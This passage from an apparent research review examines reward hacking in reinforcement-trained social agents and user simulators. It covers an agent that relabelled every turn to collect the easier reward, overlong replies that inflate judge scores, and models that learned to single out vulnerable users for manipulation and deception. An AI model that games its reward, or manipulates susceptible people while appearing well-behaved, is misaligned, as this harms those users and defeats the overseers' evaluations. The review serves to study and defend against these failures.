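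*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* controls length by comparing each reply's length with that of the real user's reply. In chat, replies between 60 and 140 percent of the real length receive no penalty. If the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, a reply twice as long as the real one loses about 0.09 and one three times as long loses about 0.23, while one point on the judge's scale is worth 0.17. A model can therefore still earn a higher reward with an overlong reply if the judge scores it high enough. The method also needs a real reply for comparison, which a simulated negotiation doesn't have.

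### An agent that chose its own reward

The fastest collapse in the LHRL-VGR experiments came in the variant where the agent labelled its own turns as goal-directed or social, and so chose which reward each reply received. After about 50 training steps, it labelled every turn social. This collapse had little to do with how the judge evaluated the text.

Wang and colleagues think reward scaling was the likely cause. The goal reward runs from 0 to 1, while the social label selected a rating for following the strategy that runs up to 5. A mediocre social reply could therefore earn more than a perfect goal-directed one wherever training compared the two. The agent would have had an incentive to avoid the goal even if Claude scored every reply fairly.

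Putting both rewards on one scale would remove that incentive, but the agent could still choose whichever test was easier. The variance gate is a better fix because it applies one test to the whole group, so switching tests can't give any reply an advantage.

### Capped rewards and retrained judges

The main model in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* learned from a different question. The judge saw a real user's reply beside a generated one and rated, from 1 to 7, which was more likely to be human. A score of 1 favored the real reply, 7 favored the generated one, and 4 was the midpoint. In preliminary runs, the researchers found reward hacking of a strange kind, in which the judge rated generated replies as substantially more human than the human ones. They responded by capping the score $s$ at 5:

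$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 now all earn 0.67. Once every reply in a GRPO group scores at least 5, they all earn the same reward from the judge, so further exaggeration doesn't increase it. The cap still rewards some overshooting, because a 5 earns more than a 4.

In a test with 360 participants across all the models, people picked the trained simulator's chat replies over the real user's 57 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 52 to 62. On Reddit threads the figure was 50 percent. This is good evidence that the gains were not confined to the training judge. But if it is a warning sign when a judge model prefers the simulator to the real person, the 57 percent deserves some suspicion too, because people and models may share a stereotype of how a chatbot user writes. The cap's contribution is unclear, since the study's main ablations vary how the model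 represents the user rather than the cap.

A cap suits this task because it has an obvious stopping point, which a goal score lacks. Ada is better off with the blanket for the whole night than for most of it, so capping her score at 8 would discard real progress along with any exaggeration.

Another option is to keep changing the judge. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated users for a mental health chatbot against a discriminator, a model that learns to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulator trained on pairs of lines that the discriminator had ranked, and a new discriminator trained on the improved simulator's output, so exploits that worked against one discriminator became training data for the next. After three rounds, the discriminator's accuracy had fallen from near-perfect to near-random.

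Zhu and colleagues argue that this design prevents reward hacking because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons in each round and never optimizes continuously against one scorer. The retraining is a more convincing part of this argument than the fixed comparisons, since training directly on preferences can produce the same rise and fall in quality as training on a reward, as Aouad and colleagues noted. The low accuracy could also mean that the simulator had learned tricks too subtle for an 8-billion-parameter discriminator trained on 1,600 sessions to detect.

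The method needs real sessions, and SOTOPIA scenarios have no comparable set of correct endings. The closest substitute would be to have people label false successes after each round of training, then retrain the judge on those labels.

### Several scores from one judge

SOTOPIA-RL tries to prevent reward hacking by averaging its goal, relationship and knowledge ratings. Yu and colleagues conclude that their improvement does not come from reward hacking, based on ablations, human ratings, and tests with other judges and partners.

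Training on the three-part reward scored 7.81 on the hard tasks, compared with 7.21 for training on the goal alone, but the ablations are less reassuring. Doubling the weight of any one part lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, with an average of 7.24, almost the same as training on the goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth part lowered it to 6.30, which is worse than imitation. The benefit depends heavily on one set of weights, which suggests that a broader reward is not a general defence.

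Yu and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several lines written by the imitation-trained agent. The model trained on all three parts raised the goal score from 6.76 to 6.85, while the model trained on the goal alone raised it to 6.97. The broader reward was no better for picking lines that lead to the goal, even though the agent trained on it scored higher.

The human ratings cover 28 conversations per agent, with two raters for each conversation.

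| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the goal alone | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Trained on all three ratings | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

Broadening the reward raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and human scores by 0.09, widening the gap between them by 0.51 points, when a defence against reward hacking should narrow it. Yu and colleagues cite the human scores as evidence that the gains carry over to people. That is reasonable for the whole method, which people rated 0.48 points above SOTOPIA-π, but the human scores show very little gain from the extra ratings. The rising correlation doesn't support the claim either, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge overrates everything by the same amount.

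The sample is too small to rule out a real gain of half a point in the human scores. The GPT-4o scores also match those for the full hard set, so they probably cover more conversations than the human scores do. The raters also scored the imitation-trained agent, but the published comparison omits those scores, so readers can't calculate how much reinforcement learning improved the human ratings.

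Length may explain part of the growing gap. The imitation-trained agent averaged 37 words per line, the goal-only agent 52 and the three-part agent 77. Conversations also grew from about 14 turns to nearly the maximum of 20. If the agent spoke half the turns, it wrote almost three times as much per conversation as before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues present these figures as evidence of sustained interaction and richer contributions. The longer output also resembles the overlong replies that Gandhi and colleagues classed as reward hacking. Re-scoring shortened versions of the same conversations would help show which description fits.

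### Are the ratings independent checks?

The three ratings do measure partly different things. Training on relationship alone raised the relationship rating to 3.61, compared with 2.49 for training on the goal alone, and training on knowledge alone raised knowledge from 4.94 to 6.06. But they all come from the same reader. Suppose each rating consists of the true quality $q_d$, a separate error $e_d$, and a bias $b$ that the judge brings to every question, such as a liking for long, warm lines. The average is then

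$$\bar r = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} q_d + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} e_d + b$$

Averaging the three ratings, like averaging a panel of judges, reduces their separate errors but not the shared bias $b$. The broader reward is less noisy, which should make learning steadier, but an agent that finds the shared bias can raise all three ratings at once.

Training on relationship alone produced a goal score of 7.24 on the hard tasks, slightly higher than training on the goal itself, which hints that the two ratings are closely linked. Friendliness may actually win concessions, or GPT-4o may give a higher goal score to any conversation that ends on good terms. Human goal scores for the relationship-trained agent would help distinguish between these explanations.

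Ratings left out of the reward can be more useful as warnings than those included in it. On the full task set, the rating for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the three-part reward, but was −0.06 after training on the goal alone. Leaking a critical secret can lower the rating by 10 points, so an average of −0.61 is equivalent to about one such leak in every 16 conversations. The agent may have learned that confiding in people improves the relationship. The average of the seven ratings still rose, so reporting only the goal and the average would have hidden the decline in secret-keeping.

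### Gains that depended on the partner

Yu and colleagues tested the finished agent with five partners and five evaluators. The table shows how much higher its goal score was than the imitation-trained agent's on the hard tasks. They kept GPT-4o as the evaluator while varying the partner, and kept the imitation-trained agent as the partner while varying the evaluator.

| Model | Gain with this model as partner | Gain with this model as evaluator |
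|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained agent | 0.99 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The gain persists when the evaluator changes. The improvement was larger when Claude scored the agent than when GPT-4o did, which is strong evidence that the agent had not merely learned preferences specific to GPT-4o. All five evaluators may still share a bias, and the human ratings are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

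Changing the partner makes much more difference. The gain was almost nine times as large with GPT-4o as the partner as with Claude. The gain with Claude is also too small to trust, because it is smaller than the difference between the agent's two scores with GPT-4o as partner and evaluator, which were 7.39 in this comparison and 7.17 in the paper's main results. Yu and colleagues cite the fact that the agent improved with every partner as evidence against reward hacking, but the very small gain with Claude weakens that evidence.

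Since the agent had trained on GPT-4o's conversations with itself, it may have learned what GPT-4o tends to accept. A less troubling explanation is that Claude is harder to move from its own goal. Comparing what each partner conceded, and when, would show whether the agent had found better arguments or a partner that was easier to persuade.

### Manipulation of susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of an agent exploiting its partner, and it predates most of these systems. Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, equivalent to a thumbs up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving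 appropriately with everyone else.

Average approval would barely show this. If 2 percent of conversations involve a vulnerable user, and manipulation raises approval among those users from 50 to 100 percent, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. Reading a small sample isn't reliable either. A random sample of 28 conversations, the number in both SOTOPIA human audits, would have a 57 percent chance of including no vulnerable users, and a sample of 100 would have a 13 percent chance. An audit should therefore deliberately include simulated users who are lonely, gullible or eager to please.

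Williams and Carroll discuss two remedies: continued safety training, and model judges that filter out problematic outputs during training. A filter faces the same difficulty as an auditor, because the behavior it needs to catch is rare and may look harmless without knowledge of the user. Giving the filter the user's profile as well as the conversation would help.

More recent work on social agents acknowledges the danger but does little to measure it. Yu and colleagues warn that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behavior. Wang and colleagues say they avoid optimizing for emotional persuasion and restrict their rewards to the task. In SOTOPIA, however, the task is often to persuade somebody. A goal reward gives Ada the same score whether she wins the blanket with a fair trade or by making Luis feel guilty, unless the judge also deducts points for harm to him or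 to the relationship.

### When the partner is also the judge

A live partner can expose a trick aimed at the judge by objecting to it, but this protection weakens when one model has both roles. The wording that makes Luis give way may also lead the judge to give a higher score.

The two effects can be separated on paper. Let $x$ be Ada's original line and $x'$ a more manipulative one, let $b$ be Luis's reply, and let $f$ be the judge's score for the conversation. The change in her expected score is

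$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu(x)}\big[f(x',b)-f(x,b)\big]}_{\text{effect on the judge}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu(x')}\big[f(x',b)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu(x)}\big[f(x',b)\big]}_{\text{effect on the partner}}$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the partner's distribution of replies to $x$. The first part changes Ada's line while keeping Luis's replies as they were. The second lets Luis respond to the new line. Training rewards only the sum, so the agent has no reason to prefer one route to the other.

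Re-scoring transcripts with other models can't reveal that a policy exploited its conversation partner, because the partner really did agree. In SOTOPIA-RL's robustness tests, the gain held up better with new evaluators than with new partners, which fits this pattern but doesn't establish manipulation.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of using one model as both partner and judge during training. SDPO came close, since GPT-4o both talked to the agent and chose what it trained on, but Kong and colleagues didn't train a matching agent with two models splitting those roles. SOTOPIA-RL changed the partner or the evaluator only after training, and never both at once.

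A direct test would extend the crossed re-scoring design to training. Researchers would train four copies of one agent, one for each combination of two models as partner and judge, then have people play the other character and rate the results. If using one model in both roles causes extra harm, the two agents trained that way should show a larger gap between training reward and human scores than the two trained with separate models.
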